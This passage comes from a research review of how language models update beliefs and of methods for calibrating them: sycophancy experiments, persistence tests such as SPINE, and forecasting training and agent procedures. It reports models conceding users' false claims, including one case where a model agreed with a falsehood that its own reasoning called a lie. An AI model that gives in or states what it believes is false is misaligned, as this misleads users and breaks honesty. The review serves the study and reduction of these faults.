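The user's opinion had a significantly larger effect than a third party's in every model. The difference would move a belief from 50% to 76% in the smallest model, but only to 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5. The first column is harder to interpret because the abstract prompt states E as a fact, while the other two mention it only as someone's reason for an opinion. A model that gave E less weight when it was presented that way would appear to discount the opinion, which may be why two figures are below 1.

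Sycophancy sometimes brought models' estimates closer to those given by Bayes' theorem. Before the user gave an opinion, the models' stated posteriors typically differed from the calculated ones by 20 to 45 percentage points. Adding the user's opinion increased this error in four models, by up to 6 points, and reduced it in two, by up to 3. When a model's posterior had been too low and the opinion raised it, the error fell in all six models. Atwell and colleagues regard this as one mistake masking another. When the posterior had been too high and the opinion raised it further, the error grew by definition.

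The calculated posterior also gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, although the paper says a rational agent should give it some. In the opening example, this benchmark would stay at 30%, so a model that correctly moved to 50% would be counted as 20 points off. The comparison between the user and a third party avoids this problem, provided the user is no better informed than the third party.

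Atwell and colleagues tested two kinds of remedy. One uses known outcomes to correct the model's priors, then multiplies each posterior's odds by the same factor that the correction changed its prior's odds. If a prior of 90% should have been 70%, a posterior of 95% becomes 83%. This reduced the error, while correcting the priors alone increased it, because the uncorrected posteriors no longer matched the corrected priors. But the correction can't reduce the user's influence, because it multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the user has given an opinion, leaving the log-odds gap between prior and posterior unchanged.

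The other remedy was to fine-tune Llama 3.2 1B on posteriors consistent with Bayes' theorem. One version cut the extra effect of the user's opinion from a factor of 3.2 to 1.1. Much of that reduction came from the model deferring to other people as well, since the effect of a third party's opinion rose from almost nothing to a factor of 1.9.

### How a model can be both stubborn and suggestible

To calculate the right update directly, researchers need to know how reliable the adviser is. A team from Google DeepMind and University College London, including Kumaran, Fleming and Markeeva, met this condition in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They published a version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

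The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model, 2,000 questions about the latitude of cities, each with two possible answers. They then gave it advice from a fictitious second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. They made the advice agree with Gemma's first answer, contradict it or leave the answer blank. They also varied whether Gemma could see its first answer or only a placeholder. They measured Gemma's confidence using its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy.

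Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden. When the researchers left the advice blank, showing Gemma its first answer made it about 21 points too confident, although it had received no new information. The effect disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model. Simple copying doesn't explain the effect, because when the researchers replaced the first answer with a wrong one on a very easy task, Gemma changed it about three-quarters of the time.

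Gemma also gave too much weight to contrary advice. A Bayesian would switch to the adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy exceeded her confidence in her own answer. The table shows the confidence at which Gemma switched half the time when its first answer was hidden, and the likelihood ratio this implies.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Correct ratio | Implied ratio |
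|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 1 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 92% | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 96% | 2.3 | 24 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way question provides no information, yet such advice often led Gemma to change answers it had been about 75% sure of. Random variation explains only a little of this, because Gemma changed hidden answers about 12% of the time when the advice was blank.

The two errors shift confidence in opposite directions, so the same model can overreact to advice when its own answer is hidden and underreact when it is visible. Suppose a model is 75% sure of an answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 56%. But suppose the model gives the advice a likelihood ratio of 12 instead of 2.3, and seeing its own answer multiplies its odds on that answer by 8. Its confidence then falls to 20% if the answer is hidden, but only to 67%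 if it is visible. The factors of 12 and 8 are invented, but Gemma's errors had the same pattern. After contrary advice, its confidence was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and 9 points too high when it was visible.

In a chat, the model can usually see its earlier answers, which may restrain its reaction to criticism and hide how strongly it would otherwise react. A forecasting system that asks for a new estimate after each report without showing the previous one would remove that restraint.

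The researchers argue that sycophancy alone can't explain these results. They would expect a sycophantic model to overweight agreement as well as disagreement, but Gemma gave roughly the right weight to supportive advice. The advice also came from another model, not the user. GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed both errors, but all of these models are now old.

### Does it matter that the claim is the user's?

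Newer models also defer to other sources. Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer most often when the endorsement came from an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool, far less often when it came from the user, and least often when it came from a friend or stranger. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's.

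They also adopted the wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, so their updates went in the right direction. It is less clear whether the updates were the right size. On a question with ten options, a source that is right 50% of the time does much better than chance. If its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it is nine times as likely to choose a given option when that option is correct as when it is wrong. It may be reasonable for a model that is unsure of the answer to follow such a source.

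Models seem to defer to a user even when they aren't trying to please that user. In one test, Shapira and colleagues told the models that only a private grader would see their answers and would score them for accuracy. The user's false claim affected the answers about as much as it did when the user would see them. Training on people's approval could still have created this habit, if the habit persists when the user won't see the answer.

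Low sycophancy can also mean that a model underreacts to everyone. On a set of questions that included some the models had first got wrong, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78%. For sources described as reliable, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 resisted users better, but it hardly distinguished them from reliable sources. Still, deference to users differs from deference to authoritative sources. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) altered the internal activations of three open-weight model families to suppress deference to a "verified source", and this affected agreement with the user much less.

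Models may trust evidence less when the user presents it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how four small open-weight models responded to unsupported pressure and to real evidence. When a user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?", Llama 3.1 8B gave up 71% of its correct answers. It corrected 61% of its wrong answers when given a reference note with supporting evidence, but only 54% when the same note began with "I think". The other three models also made fewer corrections when the note was in the user's voice. This pattern of yielding to unsupported opinions while discounting evidence fits the view that updates depend too little on the strength of the evidence. It also complicates training against sycophancy, because that training can make models less willing to accept corrections.

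### Pushback without new evidence

A challenge such as "Are you sure?" gives no reasons, but it may still carry information. If users challenge 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, a challenge has a likelihood ratio of 3 against the answer. A model that gave its answer a 90% probability should lower that to 75% and keep the answer. When researchers challenge every answer in a test, the challenges carry no information, but the model has no way to detect this.

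Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared the effects of bare challenges and stated opinions on eleven commercial models, using 240 moral dilemmas. They measured how often each model changed its answer, minus how often it did so when asked again without pushback. A fairly confident contrary opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of change by 38 points, while a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the challenge had the larger effect, 22 points compared with 13. Across ten of the models, how easily opinions moved a model was almost unrelated to how easily challenges did.

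The models changed far more answers when they were already undecided. This partly follows from Bayes' theorem, since the same evidence reverses a 55% belief more easily than a 95% one. But even on dilemmas where Claude Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, a contrary opinion made it 17.5 percentage points more likely to change its verdict.

On arithmetic problems, pushback sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out the calculation again, and it corrected wrong answers much more often than it abandoned right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work, and after a contrary opinion it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Simply counting changed answers would make both responses look like the same fault.

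Repeating a claim should barely change a model's estimate unless the user gives new reasons, just as copies of a news article add little to the original. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to a false claim, and a user who is right 70% of the time asserts it. If the model counted every repetition as independent evidence, its estimate would pass 50% on the sixth assertion.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested current models against this kind of persistence. A second language model played a user who firmly believed something false and made a new, usually fallacious argument on each turn, for up to 25 turns. A judge model recorded when the tested model asserted the false belief as its own view. The table gives the percentage of 100 factual questions on which this had happened by each turn. It includes the 2 to 8 questions per model on which the first answer did not state the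 correct position.

| Model | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 15 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 53 | 58 | 65 |

The models held out better on 100 questions that assumed a stereotype, with final rates between 20% and 62%. When models gave in, they usually did so early. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra kept about two-thirds of the factual answers they still held after ten turns through all 25, so they weren't simply adding a fixed amount of belief each time the user spoke.

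Some of these concessions may not have been changes of belief. Where models made their reasoning available, Tang and colleagues found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the turns in which a model gave in. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors, although its reasoning described agreeing as a lie. A probability taken from the reply would show a large update even though one taken from the reasoning might show none. The user is misled whether or not the model's belief changed, but improving only how the model handles evidence would not fix the cases where its reasoning was already correct.

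Repeated pressure from a user can make a model more or less likely to give in. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* found that models increasingly adopted the user's view over ten turns of rebuttals, particularly when the rebuttals drew heavily on the user's personal experience. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that process images as well as text, Grok 4.2 gave in during its reasoning 37% of the time under a single turn of pressure and only 11% of the time over several turns.

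### When the model doesn't know how reliable the user is

In most conversations, nobody tells the model how often the user is right, which is a serious objection to calling any particular update sycophantic. In the opening example, the correct answer would be 30% if the user were right half the time and 79% if the user were right nine times in ten. The move to 80% looks excessive only because the example specifies an accuracy of 70%.

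Shapira and colleagues don't settle how much weight a model should give to what the user says, but they suggest that it depends on the model's role and on the stakes. The stakes, however, should affect what a model advises, not the probability it assigns. A doctor may order a test for a disease because missing it would be dangerous, while still putting the chance of the disease at 5%.

A model can make a good estimate even when it doesn't know how reliable the user is. Suppose half of users are experts who are right 90% of the time and half are guessing between true and false. If the model can't tell which kind it is talking to, it should treat a single claim as coming from someone who is right 70% of the time and raise its estimate from 30% to 50%, as before. Developers could estimate that average by checking how often users are right when they contradict the model.

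The model can also learn about the user during the conversation. Suppose the same unknown user first asserts something to which the model gives a 1% chance. A guesser is much more likely to say this than an expert is, so the chance that the user is an expert falls from 50% to about 18%. The model should then expect the user's next claim to be right about 57% of the time, and should raise its probability for that claim from 30% to only about 36%. Researchers could test whether models do this by having a user make an obviously false claim, or an impressively accurate one, before the claim whose effect they want to measure.

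## Training models to update more steadily

Developers can try to train a model to update its estimates by the right amount. The training target they choose determines which errors the training can correct. The table compares five targets. Its last column matters because a model can look very steady by ignoring new evidence.

| Training target | What earns the highest reward | Could a model that ignores the evidence earn it? |
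|---|---|---|
| Rational forecasts | Matching the best forecast of a known process | No |
| An ideal Bayesian's answers | Choosing as a Bayesian would on the same evidence | No |
| Real outcomes | Giving accurate probabilities | No |
| Unpredictable updates | Changes of belief that the prior doesn't predict | Yes |
| Independence from the user | The same answer whatever the user believes | Yes, if the evidence is the user's opinion |

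### Rational forecasts

Gao and colleagues took their forecasting game from an experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues. In that experiment, about 207 people each saw 40 past values of a random series, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds. Depending on the series, a shock could vanish at once, fade slowly or last forever, as in a random walk. People overreacted most when shocks were short-lived and least in random walks, and Qwen3-32B did the same.

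Changing the prompt helped only a little. Telling the model that it was a sophisticated, rational investor left the error-revision coefficient, which should be zero, almost unchanged. A paragraph that explained extrapolation bias and told the model to avoid it moved the coefficient from −0.456 to −0.438 for the shortest-lived shocks and from −0.260 to −0.150 for random walks.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model, training it further on about 30,000 examples from 128 new series for each of six levels of persistence. The target for each example was the best forecast anyone could have made, rather than the value that actually came next. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the model's original weights unchanged and trains added weights, usually less than 1% as many. The training cost a few hundred dollars.

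On series the model had not seen, the coefficient was now between −0.073 and −0.003, and the researchers could not distinguish it from zero at any level of persistence. But this coefficient can be a poor measure of how much a model overreacts, so the table compares the standard deviation of the forecasts for the next value with the standard deviation that correct forecasts would have, given how the researchers built the series.

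| Persistence ρ | Right forecasts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Before training, the forecasts varied about as much as the series did, as they would if the model mostly repeated the latest value. After training, they varied by close to the right amount, except that the model still reacted a little to pure noise. The model had learned to react less when shocks were short-lived, which is better than reacting less to every shock.

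The forecasts for two periods ahead improved much less. When ρ was 0, they should all have been zero, but after training they still had a standard deviation of 12.1 and an average of 6.0. These remaining errors made the coefficient look better, because most of each revision now undid a bad earlier forecast, and that part of the revision doesn't predict the next error. If the two-period forecasts had improved as much as the one-period forecasts, the coefficient would have stayed near −0.5.

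The same researchers also trained Qwen3-32B to forecast the monthly returns of companies in the S&P 500 from their previous twelve returns, without company names or dates. Nobody knows the rational forecast of a stock's return, so they used the return that followed as the training target. They trained the model on data from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on data from 2016 to 2024.

Training stopped the model from expecting recent returns to continue, but I would not call the result a rational forecaster. Before training, a return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised the model's forecast by 3.9 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 1.2 points. In the actual data, the same difference was followed by a return about 0.5 points lower the next month, so the model had learned the right direction but probably overshot. Its average forecast also became less accurate, rising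 from 1.1% a month, which matched the actual average, to 2.9%, or about 41% a year.

Gao and colleagues describe the method as generalizable, but they trained a separate model for each task and tested it only on new data from that task. It is unknown whether a model trained on number series would also react less to a dramatic headline.

### Imitating a teacher who is still uncertain

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Nature Communications*) addresses the opposite problem, models that learn too little from new evidence. In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a simulated user and then sees which flight the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and the model should work out what the user cares about over the five rounds.

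Most models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B picked the right flight 37% of the time after both one round and five, when random guessing would give 33%. An ideal Bayesian that started with no assumptions about the user went from 58% to 81%.

The researchers fine-tuned three small models in two ways. In "oracle teaching", the model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In "Bayesian teaching", it imitated the ideal Bayesian, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the three models' average accuracy after the last round. The models trained only on flights.

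| Task | Original models | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 59% | 73% |
| Hotels | 38% | 52% | 63% |
| Web shopping | 52% | 63% | 71% |

A model learns better from the Bayesian, which makes mistakes, than from the oracle, which doesn't. Qiu and colleagues expected the Bayesian's guesses to teach a model to stay uncertain while the evidence is thin. Another possible explanation is that the oracle's answers are noisy. Suppose the evidence so far gives the three flights a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being the user's choice. The Bayesian recommends the first flight every time, while the oracle recommends it in only 60% of such cases, and nothing in the conversation explains the other 40%. With unlimited examples, a model could learn these proportions from the oracle and make the same best guess as the Bayesian, but with a limited number it may learn patterns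 that aren't there.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, used probes on the Gemma models trained on the two kinds of answer to read their beliefs about the user from their activations. They then calculated which flight an ideal decision-maker with those beliefs would recommend. For the Bayesian-taught model, these calculated choices agreed with the ideal Bayesian's 86% of the time, only slightly more often than the model's own choices did (84%). For the oracle-taught model, the figures were 78% and 69%, so it had worse beliefs and also made poorer use of them.

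Reordering the evidence in the first four rounds made no significant difference to either model's average agreement with the Bayesian. That is encouraging, though individual answers could change without affecting the average. The Bayesian-taught model's uncertainty also matched the ideal Bayesian's more closely, with a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.30 for the oracle-taught model.

In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work for Google Research, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) suggest that models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. The gains on the hotel and shopping tasks are evidence of transfer, and the shopping task used detailed descriptions of real products. But in all three tasks the model only has to infer one person's fixed preferences from that person's choices. A forecaster also has to judge how reliable a report is, whether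 it repeats an earlier one and whether the world has changed since.

The results with 500 human users suggest another limit. The original models did well from the start, apparently because their prior knowledge included common preferences, such as for cheaper flights, but they then learned nothing about the individual user. The Bayesian-taught models improved from round to round, but they clearly beat the originals only in some model families. Their teacher assigned equal prior probability to every set of preferences, so the training may have led them to discard useful prior knowledge. In a forecasting model, that would be base-rate neglect. A teacher with a realistic prior might avoid the problem, although the choice of prior made little difference with simulated users.

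### Rewarding accurate forecasts

For most real events, nobody can calculate the ideal Bayesian's answer, but the outcome eventually becomes known. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward. This is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

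Researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and, in a second run, another 100,000 generated questions. Each prompt included news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. On 1,265 later questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. The market scored 0.151. The average calibration error fell from 0.089 to 0.062.

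A proper scoring rule can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm, samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If an event has a 90% chance and the model answers 90% once and 100% once, the expected Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.10. Lower is better, so 90% is the better answer. But 100% scores slightly better when the event happens and much worse when it doesn't. With only two answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so 100% earns the higher reward nine times out of ten and training pushes the model towards it.

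Turtel and colleagues saw this happen with standard GRPO, where 39% of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 8% were in those tenths.

Larger models have also improved with this kind of training. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a 2026 post written with the forecasting company Mantic, reports that fine-tuning raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8. That put it level with the best general models in the comparison. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar past questions that resolved "yes", would have scored 22.3. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), the training used the Brier score and about 10,000 resolved questions.

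But a model's forecasts can improve even if it gets no better at updating on evidence. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, news made forecasts worse, mostly because the probabilities rose overall. Training on outcomes could teach a model to lower every forecast by the same amount, which would improve its score without improving how it weighs an article.

If training used a proper scoring rule to score a model's forecasts after each new report, the best strategy would be to give the correct posterior each time, and correct posteriors form a martingale. But Turtel and colleagues drew only one date for each question, so the model never had to revise a forecast. *Future-as-Label* (2026) also gives a single reward, when the event resolves. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), the model searches for its own evidence, but its reward depends only on the probability it submits at the end, so it could swing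 between views during the search without being penalized.

Outcomes are also a noisy way to correct an update. Suppose the right posterior is 25% and a model says 40%. The average difference between the two Brier scores would reach twice its standard error after about 130 independent questions like this, or about 1,200 if the model says 30%. When the target is the right posterior itself, a single example reveals the error. The Bayesian teacher has the same advantage over the oracle.

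Tests of one forecasting model give some direct evidence on whether outcome training makes beliefs more coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on forecasting questions generated from news, with the eventual outcome as the only training signal. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the resulting model, reports several consistency tests. One, called "expected evidence", checks the martingale property for a single piece of news. The forecast before the news should equal the probability-weighted average of the forecasts that could follow it.

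Violations of this rule fell by 18% or 19%, depending on the measure, so most of the inconsistency remained. Violations of a simpler rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, rose by 46% on one measure and 37% on the other. So a model can become a better forecaster overall while some of its probabilities become less consistent with each other.

### Penalizing predictable updates

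A more direct approach would be to penalize a model for updates that can be predicted from its prior. He and colleagues propose using their Martingale Score as a training objective. They suggest that if training lowered both the Martingale Score and the Brier score, this would be further evidence that the measure is useful, but they left the experiment for future work.

The Martingale Score can't be the whole objective, because a model that never changed its mind would score a perfect zero. It would need an accuracy term, for example:

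loss = Brier score + λ × M²

M is the Martingale Score over a batch of questions, and λ is its weight. A model that ignored the evidence would get no penalty from the second term but would do badly on the first. The Brier score should count both the model's first and last forecasts, because otherwise the model could make its updates look unpredictable by changing the prior it reports.

Although the second term may seem redundant if accurate posteriors already form a martingale, it doesn't require outcomes, so developers could apply it to questions that won't resolve for years. He and colleagues also want to use the score on contested opinions, where there may never be an outcome. In both cases, though, there is no accuracy term to penalize a model that never updates.

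Random variation in a model's answers also pushes the measured score below zero. Training could bring the score back to zero by reducing this noise, which would be good, but it could also add real entrenchment that offsets the noise's effect on the score. Averaging several answers before calculating the score, or using the correction from the biochemical experiments, would reduce this risk.

### Rewarding independence from the user

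Other work tries to stop models from moving towards the user's view. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) try to do this without telling the model which answers are correct. They use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check.

The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, after reading the user's opinion. Each time, it also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". The main part of the reward for an answer is:

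log (share of responses giving that answer / share predicted)

Suppose 60% of the responses are "false", but the typical prediction was that 45% would be. Each "false" earns log(0.60/0.45), or 0.29, and each "true" earns log(0.40/0.55), or −0.32. This part of the reward favors answers that are more common than predicted, even if they aren't the most common. A second part encourages accurate predictions.

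Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large enough group of responses, an honest answer receives a higher average reward than a sycophantic one. The proof assumes that the responses behave like Bayesian agents who share a prior and each draw a private signal from the model's honest belief. It also assumes that each signal carries information about the others, and that each response either reports its signal or repeats the user's view. Finally, the predictions of how many responses will agree with the user must be accurate. If they are too low, agreement with the user is more common than predicted and is rewarded.

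The method worked well on SmolLM3-3B, a small open-weight model. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy in the presence of that opinion rose from 80% to 93%. On four other small models, the change in the share of changed answers ranged from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 3, and none of these results was statistically significant. Some of these models had less room to improve. Qwen3-4B, for example, changed only 10% of its answers to begin with. In five-turn conversations, all five models held their position for longer on average, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them.

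It is unclear whether the method works for the reason the theory gives. Rewarding only the predictions reduced the share of changed answers by 14 points, even though that reward doesn't depend on the answer. A variant called Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups, but it produced no significant reduction. Each experiment was also run only once. Fine-tuning on examples with made-up user opinions needs correct answers, but it reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about one-eightieth of the computation.

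The larger problem is that the training target gives the user's opinion no value as evidence, because the theory treats the model's honest belief as fixed by its training and the question. The test likewise counts any changed answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. In the earlier example of a user who is right 70% of the time, training for complete independence would teach the model to stay at 30% when it should move to 50%. A better test would include some users who know more than the model, and would tell the model how reliable each user is. A well-trained model should then become more accurate after hearing from the reliable users and change its answers little after hearing from the others.

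## Updating procedures built around the model

A developer who can't retrain a model can still change the procedure it follows when new evidence arrives. The developer can have the model keep a written record of its estimate and revise it after every search. The model can also assess only how well each piece of evidence fits each outcome, while a program does the updating. Simpler options are to combine several forecasts or change the model's instructions.

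### A written belief, revised after each search

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested the first option with a system called the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. The model starts with a yes-or-no question and, if the question comes from a prediction market, the current market price. It chooses an action, such as a web search, and reads the results. It then records a probability, a confidence level, the evidence for and against with the source of each item, and the questions still open. In the same answer, it must explain why the new evidence changed its probability and choose its next action. The system adds the record and the new results to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model submits a forecast or has used ten steps.

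Despite the system's name, the model picks each new probability by judgment rather than by applying Bayes' theorem. The written record is meant to keep the model's reasoning coherent from one step to the next.

To measure the effect of the record, Murphy ran the same search procedure with and without it on 400 questions, half from prediction markets and half about data series such as share prices and temperatures. Each forecast was the average of five independent runs. The results are on a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as:

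Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score))

The index is 100 minus the typical error in percentage points (the root-mean-square error), so an average Brier score of 0.09 gives an index of 70. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Kučinskas and colleagues reported 70.6 for superforecasters and 67.9 for the best language models of the time on ForecastBench, the benchmark Murphy's questions come from.

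| Model | Index without the record | Change, market questions | Change, data questions | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | +5.3 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The overall gains for the two Gemini models are too large to be chance. GPT-5.4 gained nothing, and Murphy doesn't know why. The record also made the Gemini models' estimates vary less between runs. On market questions, the standard deviation fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points for Pro and from 10.5 to 3.2 for Flash, while it rose slightly for GPT-5.4.

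Reduced variation between runs can't explain most of the improvement, because averaging five runs had already removed most of that variation. On market questions, Pro's Brier score fell from about 0.045 to 0.025. If the variation was similar on every question, it added only about 0.002 to the 0.045. It could have added more if it was concentrated in a few questions, but the record probably also improved the forecasts that the runs had in common.

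Repeating the market price would have scored 81.5 on the market questions. Without the record, all three models scored lower, between 78.9 and 80.4, even though they were given the price. With the record, Pro scored 84.2 and Flash 83.1, so about half of Pro's gain came from catching up to the price. We would expect this if search results had been pulling the models away from a good prior and the record reduced that pull. But with 200 market questions, the gaps between the models and the price could be partly chance.

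Failed runs are another possible explanation. In earlier tests with a different model, Kimi K2.5, only 6.2% of runs on market questions ended in a submitted forecast without a record, compared with 82.4% with one. Failed runs without a record counted as forecasts of 50%, while those with a record could fall back on their latest estimate. Murphy left Kimi out of the comparison for this reason. If some Gemini runs failed in the same way, they would have made the version without a record look less accurate and less steady. The record may also have improved the model's searches rather than how it weighed what they found.

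In a smaller test, the system deleted everything except the model's latest record and the newest search result. The index rose from 72.7 to 75.1 on the 92 questions that both versions completed, a difference that could be chance. If models overreact to the latest evidence, the deletion should have lowered the index. The written summary was apparently enough for the model to keep using the earlier evidence.

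Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, tried Murphy's system on another model, GLM-4.5-Air. For questions with several possible answers, they used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The system improved the score from 0.731 to 0.671 on one benchmark. On another, it improved the score from 0.612 to 0.592, a gain well within the margin of error.

Ye and colleagues also trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air to forecast the same event on several dates. One kept a notebook of its beliefs from each date to the next, and the other started from scratch each time. The notebook brought no further gain (0.630 with it and 0.626 without on the first benchmark, 0.545 with it and 0.528 without on the second). They suggest this was because the training rewarded each forecast separately and did not reward notebook entries for improving later forecasts. Another possible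 reason is that a model that can search the whole archive again may not need its earlier probability.

### One forecast, step by step

Murphy published the detailed path of one run, which forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico that January. The site did not make the change in time.

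The model's estimate started at 50%. It dropped to 5% after the first search, on the grounds that attempts to rename places usually fail. The model then opened a WorldAtlas page, and its estimate jumped to 65% based on the executive order and Google Maps' decision to change its label. The estimate stayed there through several inconclusive searches, then fell to 28% in the final step. The model's stated reason was that WorldAtlas uses static map images, which can take such sites one to three years to update.

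This path has high excess movement, the measure introduced earlier. The squared changes, 0.45², 0.60² and 0.37², add up to a movement of 0.70. Uncertainty, p(1 − p), fell only from 0.25 to 0.20, a reduction of 0.05. The excess is therefore 0.65, of which 0.54 comes from the jump from 5% to 65%.

That jump from 5% to 65% implies a likelihood ratio of about 35. An executive order that Google had already followed might justify a ratio that large if the 5% estimate had overlooked it, but then the mistake was in the 5% estimate. A Bayesian at 5% will also sometimes rise to 65%, with a probability of at most 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. A total movement of 0.70 is also far below 2.07, which a Bayesian who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding.

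The trace also can't show that the system generally overreacts, because Murphy chose it to illustrate a late insight that the other four runs on the question missed. Five runs on each of 400 questions would give 2,000 paths, which should be enough to test properly whether the system overreacts.

The last step is the oddest, because the model lowered its estimate by 37 points without finding anything new. According to Murphy, it combined two concerns that its earlier results had already raised. A Bayesian would have lowered her estimate when she first saw those results. The drop was therefore a delayed reaction to old evidence, though it looks like a sharp reaction to late evidence.

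### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Murphy also tested a procedure that does apply Bayes' theorem, or something close to it. After each search, a model reads the results twice. Once it assumes that the answer to the question will be yes, and once that it will be no. Each time it rates how typical the results would be of such a world, from 0 to 10. A program turns the two ratings into a log-likelihood ratio λ and adds it to the running log-odds:

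λ = log [(rating if yes + 0.5) / (rating if no + 0.5)]

final log-odds = starting log-odds + α × (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_T)

The 0.5 prevents a rating of zero from producing an infinite ratio. The tempering coefficient α discounts all the evidence by the same proportion. At α = 1 the program uses the ratios unchanged, and at α = 0 the evidence has no effect.

Suppose the ratings are 8 and 4. The likelihood ratio is 8.5/4.5, or about 1.9, which would raise a probability of 10% to 17%. With α at 0.35, the ratio shrinks to 1.25 and the probability rises only to 12%.

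Murphy asked for typicality because asking directly for a log-likelihood ratio worked worse. The answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

The test used 80 questions and replayed the same search results for every method. The versions in the table differ in what the model could see when it rated the results. For each version, Murphy reports the value of α that worked best.

| Method | Best α | Brier Index |
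|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate, no evidence | – | 63.1 |
| Search results rated on their own | 0.05 | 63.1 |
| Also shown all earlier results | 0 | 63.1 |
| Also shown the search query and the written record of evidence | 0.35 | 64.9 |
| Short summaries of the results, with earlier summaries and the record | 0.35 | 65.7 |
| The model's own update | – | 70.4 |

The program's best version scored 65.7, against 70.4 for the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster's own judgment. The Brier score fell from 0.136 for the starting estimates to 0.117 with the program and 0.088 with the model's own update. The program therefore achieved about 40% of the model's improvement from the same evidence, even though Murphy gave it an advantage by choosing α on the same questions used for scoring. With 80 questions, the differences among the program's versions are probably too small to interpret.

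### Why formal Bayes lost

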